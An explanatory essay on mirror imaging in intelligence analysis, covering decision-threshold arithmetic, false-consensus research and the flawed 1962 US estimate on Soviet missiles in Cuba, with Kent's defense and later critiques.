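# Mirror imaging: misjudging a rival's intentions by assuming it thinks as we do

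## What mirror imaging is and what it is not

In 1977 US intelligence agencies received evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many of their analysts dismissed it, reasoning that South Africa had no enemy on whom it could usefully drop a bomb, but the country went on to build six nuclear bombs. Intelligence officers call this error mirror imaging, which means predicting a rival's choice by assuming, without evidence, that it shares one's own aims, way of weighing risk, doctrine or self-image.

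The South African case comes from *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which the CIA published for analysts. Richards Heuer, who wrote its chapters while working for the agency, described mirror imaging as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. When analysts do not know how the other side thinks, they assume it would do what the United States would do in its place. The usual sign is a sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government."

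Assuming that a rival thinks as we do is mirror imaging only when the assumption is made without evidence. An analyst who has read a rival's war plans and found them much like those of the analyst's own country is not mirror imaging when predicting similar behavior. The fault lies in how the analyst reached the judgment, so a wrong forecast does not prove mirror imaging. A right one does not rule it out either, because rivals quite often want what we would want.

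Experienced analysts resent being accused of mirror imaging, with some justification. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, defended them in an essay that Bruce (2016) reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. He pointed out that many of the people who assessed the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had spent years studying how Soviet leaders behaved, and nobody could fairly accuse them of taking Khrushchev for an American. But they still had gaps in their knowledge, and to produce a coherent account they filled those gaps with what "American-trained rationalists" would find sensible. On this view, mirror imaging rarely comes from plain ignorance. Analysts fall into it where their expertise runs out, often on the question that matters most to the forecast.

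### Why intentions are harder to judge than capabilities

An intentions estimate is a judgment of what a foreign government means to do, rather than what it can do. *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (PBS News, 2026) covers an interview in which the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, made a claim of this kind. In the same interview, he said that US intelligence knows exactly what Iran is doing with its nuclear program. Nuclear work needs buildings, equipment and staff, which satellites and informants can observe, whereas the forecast about Russia concerns a decision that Vladimir Putin can still change.

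Heuer explained the difference by separating two kinds of analysis. To judge whether an army division is ready for combat, analysts follow an agreed procedure, so the quality of the answer depends mostly on the data, and two competent people with the same data should roughly agree. Political forecasting has no such procedure. Analysts interpret each report with a mental model of how the country works, much of it unspoken, and the answer depends at least as much on the model as on the reports. Experience does little to correct the model because analysts seldom get systematic feedback, and when a predicted event happens, they usually cannot tell whether it happened for the reasons they gave.

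In the United States, the weightiest of these judgments appear in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which set out the intelligence agencies' agreed view of a question. A directive quoted in FAS's *A New DNI Directive on the National Intelligence Council* calls their contents the agencies' "authoritative written judgments". The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, runs the process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* and the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, the council first circulates terms of reference, which set the questions, drafters and timetable. One or more analysts write a draft, and the council criticizes it. Agency representatives then review the text line by line and attach a level of confidence to each key judgment, while the officers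 who collect the intelligence check the sources. Finally, the agency heads approve the document. OODA Loop, a security news site, reported that discussions of one estimate's terms began in October 2006, a draft reached the agencies in May 2007, and the agency heads approved the estimate on June 21. The agencies have also produced a faster version, the special estimate (SNIE), for pressing questions.

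This procedure is better at catching a weak source or an overstated sentence than an assumption that everyone in the room shares. Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates in 1962, reckoned that at least a thousand intelligence professionals had contributed, directly or indirectly, to that year's mistaken judgment that Moscow would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. The procedure also needs agencies that pool what they know and analysts who feel free to dissent, and both have recently come into doubt. Officials told a newspaper that sharing had broken down, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*, and Curlee (2026) argued in *What They Want to Hear* that analysts are learning from firings and revoked security clearances to keep quiet.

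### The threshold for action

A little arithmetic shows how an analyst can have every fact about the military balance right and still get the decision wrong. Suppose a government is considering a step, such as an invasion, that will either succeed or fail. Let *p* be its chance of success, *G* what the government gains by success and *L* what it loses by failure, both measured against doing nothing. On average the step is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. That is more than zero, so that acting beats waiting, whenever

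*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

An analyst might think a rival leader sees a gain of 1 from success and a loss of 4 from failure. The analyst would then expect the leader to attack only if the chance of success is above 4/5, or 80%. But if the leader in fact sees a gain of 3 and a loss of 2, the threshold is 2/5, or 40%. If both believe the chance of success is 50%, the analyst predicts restraint but the leader attacks.

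With these invented numbers, better intelligence on the rival's army would not have helped, because the analyst and the leader already agreed about the odds. The mistake also does no visible harm most of the time. The analyst rightly predicts restraint when the chance of success is below 40% and action when it is above 80%. The forecast fails only between those thresholds, so an analyst can hold a badly wrong picture of a leader for years and still compile a good record. Davis compared analysis that relies on a settled picture of this kind to a nuclear power plant, which is excellent for production in between meltdowns.

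The analyst and the leader may agree on how good victory would be and how bad defeat would be. On a scale where defeat is 0 and victory is 5, an analyst who places the rival's present situation at 4 sees a gain of 1 from success and a loss of 4 from failure. A leader who places it at 2 sees a gain of 3 and a loss of 2. The difference between 80% and 40% can therefore come entirely from how tolerable the leader finds doing nothing. Outsiders tend to miss this because they assume anybody could live with a situation that suits them.

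### Four things an analyst can project

Aims are the most obvious thing an analyst can wrongly assume a rival shares. The analysts who dismissed the South African test site could find no target for a bomb, so they set *G* close to zero. But the bomb's purpose did not require a target. President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament in 1993 that if the country's position grew desperate, the plan was to reveal the weapons confidentially to a major power such as the United States, in the hope of persuading that power to intervene.

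A rival can also share our aims but weigh risk differently. Two governments may want the same province equally, while one fears a failed war above all and the other expects to fall from power if it does nothing. In the formula, this changes the size of *L* relative to *G*. A cautious analyst who assumes a rival weighs risk the same way will judge a step too dangerous for any sensible leader, as US analysts did before the Cuban missile crisis.

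Doctrine, meaning beliefs about how force works, mainly affects *p*. In the worked example, the analyst and the leader agreed on a 50% chance, but they could have disagreed. American planners in the 1970s developed options for limited nuclear strikes, on the theory that both sides would limit their choice of targets and weapons even after the first nuclear explosions. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a report for the research organization RAND, Snyder (1977) argued that this theory conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs and that Soviet leaders might not observe the American idea of mutual restraint. If so, an American estimate of the chance that a nuclear war would stay limited was a poor guide to the estimate on which Moscow would act.

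The last element is self-image, or how we assume the rival sees us. Schwartz (1980), in a book on Soviet perceptions of the United States, observed that the Kremlin based much of what it attempted, or refrained from attempting, on how it expected Americans to behave. Analysts know, or think they know, that their own government plans no attack, and they easily assume that the rival knows it too. But a rival that expects an attack will see little value in waiting and will act more readily. Heuer likened the difficulty to chess, where players see their own options fairly well but find it much harder to see the board as their opponent does.

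The four often occur together, and historians cannot always distinguish them. The distinction is still useful because each is corrected by different evidence. An analyst who knows what a leader wants still needs other evidence, such as military manuals, to learn what the generals believe about escalation. Even a complete set of those manuals will not show whether the leader thinks we are about to strike.

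### Errors that resemble it

Ethnocentrism is the broader fault of treating one's own culture as the standard for understanding or judging others. The sociologist William Graham Sumner introduced the idea in the early twentieth century, according to EBSCO's *Ethnocentrism*. Ken Booth's *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979) brought it into the study of war, and The Strategy Bridge's *The Mote in Their Eye* (2022) lists the three senses in which he used the word: a group's belief in its own superiority, a technical name for a bias in social science, and a synonym for being bound by one's culture. Mirror imaging belongs under the third. The first can produce the opposite mistake, as when a general staff writes off an enemy's soldiers as too backward to handle modern weapons. The two mistakes differ in whether the analyst took the rival to be like the analyst's own side or beneath it.

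Confusing mirror imaging with the rational-actor assumption does more damage, since it leads people to conclude that a surprising rival must be mad. The assumption is only that a government picks the option that best serves its aims given its beliefs, whatever those aims and beliefs are. *Strategic Culture*, an essay proposing a research program on that subject, adds that a rational actor's values are often not material ones, so nobody can assess them accurately without studying the actor. The usual labels obscure the difference between the two ideas. Davis treated "rationality bias" as another name for mirror imaging, and Booth, as The Strategy Bridge reports, attacked a model in which the enemy both maximizes value and reasons much as we do. An analyst can accept that the enemy maximizes value without accepting that it reasons like us. To tell which assumption was wrong, the analyst can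 put the rival's own values and beliefs into the formula. If the choice now makes sense, as it does for the leader who attacks at 50% with a threshold of 40%, the analyst was mirror imaging. If it still looks foolish, the rational-actor assumption has failed.

Mirror imaging differs from wishful thinking, in which forecasters predict what they would like to happen. Davis distinguished motivated biases, which come from ideology or political preference, from unmotivated ones, which come from the ordinary workings of the mind, and classed mirror imaging as unmotivated. To tell the two apart, one can check whether analysts who dreaded the predicted outcome also predicted it. If they did, hope cannot explain their forecast. The two can also occur together. For example, the analysts who drafted the Cuba estimate also knew that President Kennedy would welcome a reassuring answer.

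In deception, the rival deliberately misleads the analyst. To separate it from mirror imaging, one can ask whether the analyst would have held the same belief without the material the rival planted. Often the analyst would have, because a competent deceiver prefers to reinforce a belief the victim already holds, as Egypt did before it attacked Israel in 1973. In such a case, mirror imaging may have produced the belief and deception sustained it, so an explanation that names only one is incomplete.

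### Where the term came from

The phrase entered the study of the Cold War with almost the opposite meaning. In 1961 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner published an account of a trip through the Soviet Union, where he had talked with ordinary people in Russian. He found that they saw America the same way Americans saw the Soviet Union, as a country whose warlike government deceived its own people and could not be trusted. Bronfenbrenner called this a "mirror image". Unlike analysts who assume a rival is much like themselves, people who hold this kind of mirror image think the rival is quite different from them.

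By 1976 critics of the CIA were using the term in its later meaning. They included Team B, a panel of outside experts who used it to criticize the agency's estimates of Soviet strategy. Snyder's report appeared the next year. Its wider target was a style of game theory that treated both sides as "generic strategists" with no culture or preconceptions. Snyder proposed replacing them with the idea of strategic culture, the habits of thought about force and risk that a country's leaders and officers absorb from its history and institutions. Snyder cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs could slowly change, and that in a crisis the pressures of the moment might matter as much as doctrine.

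Booth widened the argument from nuclear planning to strategy in general, including the arms race, détente and the Middle East. His remedy was cultural relativism, which meant studying an enemy on its own terms before theorizing about what it would do. FPRI's *Know Thy Enemy* (2015) quotes a similar view from the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie, that good strategy "presupposes good anthropology and good sociology".

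Baroch (1982) used the idea more combatively in *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Baroch argued that Western governments misread Moscow because they judged it by the standards of typical Western states, when Marxist-Leninist ideology drove it. In a report that Baroch quoted, the CIA suspected that Soviet contacts deliberately encouraged this mistake by telling Westerners that the Kremlin had moderates and hard-liners and that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was a moderate who needed concessions. The warning was reasonable, but it could justify nearly any degree of suspicion, because evidence that Soviet leaders behaved like other politicians now counted as possible propaganda. Such suspicion can lead to exaggerated difference, the error of assuming that a rival is more alien or more hostile than it is. Echevarria (2013), in an article also called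 *Strategic Culture*, found the same weakness in the scholarship that grew out of Snyder's report. Echevarria valued the report for exposing the limits of mirror imaging, but thought later scholars had drifted into national stereotypes, since anyone who sets out to find cultural differences will find them.

Heuer, meanwhile, was writing for colleagues inside the CIA. The chapters of his book date from 1978 to 1986, with later additions, and the agency published them together in 1999, a year after India's nuclear tests took it by surprise. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed that failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set", and Heuer quoted the phrase in his warning against mirror images. Heuer accepted that an analyst with no insight into another government's thinking may have to rely on mirror imaging, but said the analyst should never put much confidence in the result.

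## Why people reason from themselves, and when it is sound

Heuer advised putting little confidence in mirror imaging. The right amount of confidence depends on how much a person's own likely choice reveals about someone else's. Psychologists have studied this since at least 1931, when Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in an exam expected more cheating from others. By the time Krueger and Clement (1994) wrote *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, more than a hundred studies had found the same kind of link.

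### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House ran the best-known experiments, reported in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice, and asked what percentage of their peers would choose each way. The students then said what they would do themselves. In one story, a supermarket chain asks to use a shopper's unrehearsed praise in a television commercial. Students who would have agreed guessed that 76% of their peers would agree, while those who would have refused guessed that 57% would. The gap was in the same direction for all four stories and averaged 17 percentage points.

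Hypothetical choices have no consequences, so the researchers also tested a real one. They asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". On average, those who agreed thought that 62% of students would agree, and those who refused thought that 33% would. The actual figure was 60%. The first group's estimate was almost exactly right and the second's was far too low, although both groups had relied on their own reactions. Projection works well for people who are typical, but the students had no way of knowing whether they were.

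Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mostly mix with others like themselves, and they find their own choice easier to imagine than the alternative. They also have to fill in missing details. A student reading the supermarket story must imagine how pushy the interviewer was, and that affects both the student's own choice and the student's prediction of what others would choose. An analyst who pictures a foreign cabinet meeting has a similar problem, because the considerations that come to mind are likely to be the ones that would sway the analyst.

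The students also drew stronger conclusions about the personality of people who chose differently from them. Those who refused to wear the sandwich board, for example, thought that wearing it revealed a lot about a person. This may help explain why the same observers can assume that a rival will act as they would, and then exaggerate how strange it is after it surprises them.

### Starting from one's own view and stopping too soon

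Epley, Keysar and colleagues proposed in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004) that people estimate another person's view by starting with their own and adjusting it in steps until it seems plausible for the other person. In this account, people usually stop too close to their own view because they settle on the first plausible answer they reach.

One of their experiments used answering-machine messages. Ninety-six students read about a man called Tom who had, for instance, seen a comedian on a friend's recommendation and either loved or hated the show. They then heard Tom leave a message saying the comedian was hilarious, and predicted whether the recipient would think he was being sarcastic. The recipient did not know whether Tom had enjoyed the show, so the students' own knowledge should not have affected their predictions. Students who had only three seconds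 to answer predicted that the recipient would hear sarcasm in 66% of the messages that followed a bad experience and 28% of those that followed a good one. For students who could take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Another experiment tested where people stop adjusting away from their own view. Some students estimated how many readers out of 100 would take an e-mail from Tom as sincere, and others gave the lowest and highest figures they found plausible. When the students knew that Tom had had a bad experience, the average estimate was 61%, near the bottom of a plausible range of 59% to 73%. When they knew that his experience had been good, it was 78%, at the top of a range of 64% to 78%. The ranges overlap so much that moving each estimate a little further into its range would have removed most of the bias. In a taste test, students who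 knew which cup held Coke and which held Pepsi overestimated how many uninformed drinkers could tell them apart, but a cash prize for accuracy lowered their average guess from 65% to 54%, close to the true figure of about 50%.

Intelligence analysts often work under time pressure like that of the hurried condition. Heuer, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), observed that policymakers most want an interpretation within two or three days of an event, when there is still little evidence, so the analyst has to rely on preconceptions. Thomas Fingar similarly noted in *Intelligence Analysis*, a collection edited by Fischhoff and Chauvin (2011), that timely advice often matters more than precise advice. A full National Intelligence Estimate can take months, which should leave time to adjust, but by then the first judgment has been written down, and Heuer argued that both the analyst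 and the agency have a stake in defending it. New reports arrive a few at a time, and no single one seems important enough to overturn the established view.

People can also start from a wrong estimate of how they themselves would react. Van Boven, one of the psychologists who worked on the answering-machine experiments, describes people as judging another person's emotional reactions in two steps. They first estimate how they would react in that person's situation, then adjust for differences between the two of them. An analyst who has never governed a country may get the first step wrong, and so misjudge what any leader, including an American one, would do in a crisis. Better knowledge of the rival's culture would correct only the second step.

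### When one's own choice is evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1999) argued that one's own behavior is some evidence of what is common, because any given individual, oneself included, is more likely to show a common behavior than a rare one. He had already disputed, in 1989, the implication of the phrase "false consensus" that people are wrong to consult themselves.

The argument can be made exact. Let θ be the share of a population that would choose as you would. If you know nothing else, you might treat every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, and your estimate of the share would be 1/2. Now count yourself as one member of the population picked at random. You were twice as likely to turn out this way if the share is 80% as if it is 40%, so each possible share should get a weight proportional to its size. The new estimate is the weighted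 average:

∫θ·θ dθ / ∫θ dθ = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

Someone who would choose the other way can use the same reasoning to conclude that only 1/3 of the population would choose as you do. The estimates of two people who reason perfectly can therefore differ by 33 points. In the sandwich-board experiment, the two groups' estimates were 62% and 33%, close to what the calculation gives. A gap between the groups therefore does not prove bias, although psychologists had treated it as proof.

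By the same calculation, your own choice should quickly lose its influence as you observe other decisions. If you have observed *n* decisions, including your own, and *k* of them match your choice, the estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If you start with only your own choice and then learn of eight comparable decisions by a rival, none of them like yours, *n* is 9 and *k* is 1, so the estimate falls from 2/3 to 2/11, or about 18%.

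| Rival's decisions, all unlike yours | Estimate if you count your own choice | Estimate from the rival's decisions alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 (67%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| 2 | 2/5 (40%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| 4 | 2/7 (29%) | 1/6 (17%) |
| 8 | 2/11 (18%) | 1/10 (10%) |

The middle column assumes that you and the rival belong to the same population, which is the assumption most open to challenge. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, defended it with the example of two tourists choosing between unfamiliar foods. If one likes the look of a dish, they can reasonably guess that the other will too, because the two probably have similar tastes. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) likewise held that projection is rational when your own type is informative about the other person's, and a mistake otherwise. If you and the rival have nothing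 relevant in common, the right-hand column applies and you should give your own choice no weight, even at the start.

Whether a rival is similar enough depends on the question. Heuer noted that terrain, weather and supplies often point to one best way to conduct a military operation, whoever is in command. An American officer can therefore learn something about where a foreign army will cross a river by asking where an American army would cross it. The officer's own feelings about losing a province are a much weaker guide to whether a foreign leader could bear to lose one.

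Projection is sound as a first guess when there is little direct evidence about the rival and good reason to think it resembles us on the question at hand. Once direct evidence arrives, our own choice should count as one observation at most. An analyst who still puts the chance at 67% after eight contrary decisions has in effect ignored those decisions. Governments rarely make eight comparable decisions about war, so analysts often work near the top of the table, where it matters most whether they should count their own choice.

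Guessing what the rival expects of us is even less reliable. In Vanberg's model, each member of a group is likely, but not certain, to share a common inclination. If that chance is 80%, a person who feels drawn to one option should put the chance that another person feels the same at 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. But that person should expect the other to put only a 56% chance (0.68² + 0.32²) on the first person's choosing it. A person's own inclination is therefore weak evidence of what others expect that person to do, even among people who are very much alike.

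### What people do with evidence about others

Dawes showed that projection can be rational, and Krueger and Clement tested whether people do it rationally. They had 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimate how many of its participants had agreed to wear the sign. The students then had to imagine that they had met one participant, then three, then twenty, all of whom had agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the sign gave estimates about 20 points higher than students who would not. According to the formula, twenty unanimous cases should have raised both groups' estimates above 90% and reduced the gap to less than 5 points. The estimates were actually 67% and 52%, a gap of 15 points.

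Part of this was a general reluctance to learn from samples. Another 97 students answered similar questions about colored chips in an urn. After twenty blue chips in a row, they estimated that 84% of the chips were blue, where the formula gives 95%. They also adjusted their estimates too little, but came much closer to the formula than the students who were judging people.

In another experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test and then estimated how many adults would agree. Some read an explanation of the bias beforehand, some saw the true figure after each estimate, and some got both, but all three groups projected their own answers onto others about as much as students who got neither. In a third experiment, students learned how one randomly chosen person had answered a question. They correctly expected that person's estimate of public opinion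 to lean towards the person's own answer, but in their own final estimates they gave their own answer more than twice as much weight as the other person's.

The students still had reason to consult their own answers. In the experiment with 40 statements, their estimates were only slightly correlated with the true figures, and that correlation disappeared when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. Those answers were the only useful evidence the students were using. But students with unusual opinions projected just as much as those with common ones, so projection helped some and misled others.

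Economists have found conditions in which the bias goes away. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2000), Engelmann and Strobel had groups of sixteen people choose between two options, then paid them for accurately estimating how others had chosen. When participants also saw some of the others' choices, they gave their own choice too little weight, if anything. In the follow-up, *The False Consensus Effect* (2004), the bias returned when participants had to make a small mental effort to retrieve that information. Assembling evidence about a foreign leader's thinking takes far more effort, so these experiments give only modest reason to expect that intelligence agencies can avoid the bias.

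### From judging a person to judging a government

Most of these experiments asked students about other students or the general public, who are very different from a hostile government. *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'* (Riketta and Sacramento, 2008) cites a review of 48 studies in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated 0.46 on average with their descriptions of their own group, but only 0.13 with their descriptions of other groups. In the paper's own two experiments, participants saw another group as less like themselves when it competed with their group than when it cooperated. This evidence suggests that analysts project less onto an enemy than onto an ally, and may even see the enemy as their opposite.

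This makes it hard to explain mirror imaging by the false consensus effect alone. One possible answer is that such studies compare traits and attitudes, whereas the mistakes in intelligence cases often concern how a rival weighs its options. An analyst can think a dictator cruel, dishonest and quite unlike any American, yet still assume he would decide a war wasn't worth fighting. This explanation seems plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

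Government leaders also differ from most people in how they were selected. Dawes's calculation treats everyone as a random member of one population, but someone who has risen to the top of a one-party state has survived decades of selection for qualities that an intelligence agency does not look for when it hires. The agency also hires selectively, so its staff tend to resemble one another. If an analyst and nine colleagues would all make the same choice in the rival's place, the formula gives 11/12, or 92%. That is a good estimate of what another analyst at the agency would do, but it contains no information about the rival. Analysts can easily mistake their agreement for evidence, which may be one reason the 1962 Cuba estimate was wrong even though about a thousand professionals worked on it.

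A government's decision may also come from a group. Suppose that each of five members of a ruling committee has a 2/3 chance of choosing as you would, independently of the others. If a majority decides, the committee has a 79% chance of choosing as you would. If your preferred step needs a unanimous vote, the chance is 13%. Even an analyst who understood every member perfectly would need to know the voting rule, which in many governments is unwritten and depends on which members fear which others.

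Secrecy limits the evidence that could correct a bad first guess. The participants in Engelmann and Strobel's experiment saw a fair sample of other people's choices. Analysts see only the decisions that a rival announces or fails to hide. These may differ systematically from the ones it keeps secret, so analysts may learn much less from them than from a random sample of the same size.

A rival can also plant evidence, and Heuer concluded that deceptions that reinforce the target's existing beliefs seldom fail. If analysts expect a rival to act as they would, the rival only has to plant a few signs that it will, and the analysts will count them as independent confirmation. Such beliefs can survive even when the other side tries to destroy them. During the Second World War, British intelligence secretly turned a German agent and later tried to discredit him so that the other agents it controlled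 would look more trustworthy. The Germans went on believing he was loyal, however blatantly he behaved.

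## Misjudging a rival's tolerance for risk: Cuba in 1962 and Ukraine in 2022

On September 19, 1962, the heads of the US intelligence agencies approved a special estimate, SNIE 85-3-62, which concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The first missile equipment had probably arrived there less than two weeks earlier. An American U-2 spy plane photographed a launch site on October 14, and the crisis that followed brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The estimate has become a standard example of mirror imaging. Historians can examine that criticism closely because the US government has declassified the estimate's conclusions, the cables of the one senior official who disagreed, and a defense of the estimate by the man responsible for it.

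### How the agencies reached their judgment

Fidel Castro's government had survived an invasion by CIA-trained exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. From late July 1962, Soviet ships brought arms and personnel to Cuba in unprecedented quantities. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) argued that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming Castro to deter an American attempt to overthrow him. It therefore concluded that Moscow would see the danger in an offensive base, which might provoke the invasion Moscow was trying to prevent.

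The drafters thought Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles if it believed it could do so without an American military reaction. They wrote that medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach American cities, would bring "considerable military advantage", but they thought a submarine base was more likely. Either step, they wrote, would show a far greater willingness to raise the level of risk than Moscow had shown so far.

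Richard Lehman, a CIA officer, reviewed the agency's performance that November and quoted more of the argument in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962). The drafters saw that missiles in Cuba could make up for the small number of Soviet missiles able to reach the United States from Soviet territory. They allowed that defying Washington might be worth a good deal to Moscow "if they could get away with it". They rejected the idea that Moscow would put missiles there because the Soviets would "almost certainly" expect a dangerous American reaction. The agencies had noticed what Khrushchev stood to gain, but their forecast depended on what they thought he believed about his chances of getting away with it.

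According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, an earlier long-range estimate had called Soviet bases in the region unlikely "for some time to come" because their value "in Soviet eyes" would probably not outweigh the risks. By September the drafters rated the possible gains more highly but still predicted Soviet restraint.

The analysts had little direct evidence. U-2 flights on August 29 and September 5 had photographed anti-aircraft missile sites, missile boats and a coastal defense site, all of which fitted a plan to protect Cuba. Lehman judged that the first convoys carrying medium-range missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area on about September 17, so earlier flights could not have photographed it there. People who saw the convoys reported them, but agents in Cuba had to mail their reports in secret writing, and refugees had to leave the country first. None of the reports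 reached Washington before the agencies approved the estimate.

Analysts also had good reason to distrust such reports. CIA files held 211 reports of missiles or related activity in Cuba from before 1962, and every one was false or a misreading of something else. Several hundred reports of Soviet weapons arrived before the Soviet Union had sent Cuba any.

With no direct evidence, the drafters relied on precedent. As far as they knew, Moscow had never stationed such missiles outside its own territory, even in Eastern Europe, and it had usually been careful in earlier crises. In fact, Moscow had briefly stationed nuclear-armed medium-range missiles in East Germany in 1959, as the historians Matthias Uhl and Vladimir Ivkin showed after the Cold War. Even an unbroken record of caution would have left some doubt. By the formula in the previous section, ten cautious decisions in a row would put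 the chance that the next would be bold at 1/12, or about 8%. A bold step would still be unlikely, but 8% is too high to dismiss when that step would put nuclear missiles within range of Washington.

The record of caution also had a recent exception. In August 1962, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea, Soviet crews took six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. Lehman pointed out that Moscow had thus accepted some risk of fighting an American ally for a goal that was not vital to it, though the risk was far smaller than in Cuba. He also faulted the estimate for giving too little weight to the speed of the Cuban buildup and to the likelihood that Soviet troops were running the new sites. The drafters were still thinking of the slower aid programs in Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, where local forces were supposed to operate the weapons.

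The mistake probably did less practical harm than its fame suggests. From September 5 until October 14, no U-2 flew over western Cuba, where the first missile sites were being built. This was mainly because officials feared the diplomatic consequences of losing a plane to the new anti-aircraft missiles. Lehman found no sign that anyone had used the estimate to argue against flights.

### Kent's defense

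Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), published in the CIA's classified journal. He admitted that the estimate "came down on the wrong side" but argued that any method would sometimes fail on such a question. The CIA's inspector general had found only eight reports, out of more than a thousand pieces of information, that could be linked to the offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, but those had all come too late.

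He also explained why he had not warned of the worst. An agency that predicts everything an enemy could do, he argued, will either lose its audience or frighten it into a bad decision. Listing possibilities without choosing among them is safer for the analyst but of little use to officials who have to plan. Both points are fair, but the drafters could still have said how much their forecast depended on Moscow's view of the United States.

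Critics told Kent that his staff should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. He thought this was as obvious as telling a pastry cook that flour is useful. He wrote that trying to see as the other side sees was the first rule of the trade, and that intelligence services hired people who had spent years studying one country for this reason. He was equally impatient with the suggestion that analysts should playact as the Kremlin. His complaint has some merit, because an analyst told to think like the enemy still doesn't know which of the enemy's beliefs he has misjudged.

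Kent then listed four assumptions behind most forecasts of what a foreign leader will do:

1. The leader is sane.
2. The leader cannot decide on a whim, and must at least discuss the matter with advisers.
3. The leader knows the country's traditions, its accepted interests and the policies meant to protect them.
4. The leader is well informed.

When all four hold, a foreign leader's choices are narrow enough for experts to predict fairly reliably, and Kent said estimates had done so in hundreds of cases. The first held in Cuba, because although Khrushchev took a huge gamble, he planned it carefully and gave it up when it failed. The third also mostly held. His move was much bolder than Soviet leaders usually made, but he made it to protect an ally and narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons, which any Soviet leader would have recognized as national interests.

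The second assumption was formally correct, since Khrushchev took the plan to the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and it agreed. But few people knew of the plan. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022), a few senior officials carried the planning papers by hand and sent nothing about the operation by radio, even in code. This secrecy hid the plan from the Americans, but also from Soviet experts on America who might have objected.

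The fourth assumption was the one that clearly failed. Khrushchev expected the missiles to stay hidden until they were ready to fire, and he misjudged what Kennedy would do when he learned of them. Kent suspected that the Soviet system was partly to blame. He thought the Kremlin might trust stolen documents over an ambassador's reading of American newspapers, and that Soviet intelligence passed on raw reports with little evaluation. He could not believe that Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, would have endorsed the plan if Moscow had asked him. Heitchue blamed Khrushchev himself, who acted as his own intelligence analyst.

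In the best-known sentence of his article, Kent wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." This is an odd defense, because Kent was conceding that the agency had forecast Soviet policy by working out what a well-informed Soviet leader ought to do. He argued that no estimating process could be expected to foresee a "dramatically wrong decision". But an enemy's mistakes are as important as its sensible decisions to a government that has to live with the consequences.

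### A Western decision-maker who spoke Russian

Michael Douglas Smith answered Kent in the same journal 43 years later, in *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007). His central charge was that Kent's colleagues never examined their own model of a Soviet leader. They had imagined a "Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion and the pressures on American officials. In particular, they assumed that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro, and Smith found no sign in Kent's article that anyone had tested this assumption.

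Kent's own account supports him. The analysts had considered the American public's outrage over Cuba, estimated that the Soviets "must be aware" of it, and asked whether Moscow would run great risks at such odds. But they were judging the odds as people in Washington saw them. Even after the crisis, Kent found it extremely hard to follow the Soviet logic, or to blame himself for not thinking the same way.

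Smith's criticism is more exact than the usual claim that the analysts assumed Khrushchev thought like an American. They took account of Soviet aims and the Soviet history of caution, and they considered what he might think of the United States. But they also assumed he knew, as they did, how strongly Americans would react, which in the terms used earlier is projection of self-image.

It is less clear that Smith's remedy would have helped. He proposed that analysts list and check their assumptions, and suggested that doubts about Moscow's understanding might have led Washington to state its position plainly to the Soviets. Kennedy did publicly warn against offensive missiles in Cuba, on September 4 and again on September 13, so by the time the agencies approved their estimate, they had better grounds than in the spring for assuming that Moscow knew the American position. But the warnings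 came too late to matter, since Khrushchev had made his decision months before and the equipment was already arriving. For the check to be useful, analysts would have had to make it before any buildup gave them a reason to.

The drafters could have made a smaller change by writing that missiles were unlikely if Moscow expected a strong American response, and that they had little evidence of what Moscow expected. Readers would then have had more reason to ask for another reconnaissance flight.

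### Khrushchev's values and his beliefs

Lehman called the estimate's judgment of how much risk Moscow would accept "gravely in error". Khrushchev may have been more willing to gamble than the analysts thought, or he may have been as cautious as they thought but believed the gamble was fairly safe, and an outside observer could not tell which.

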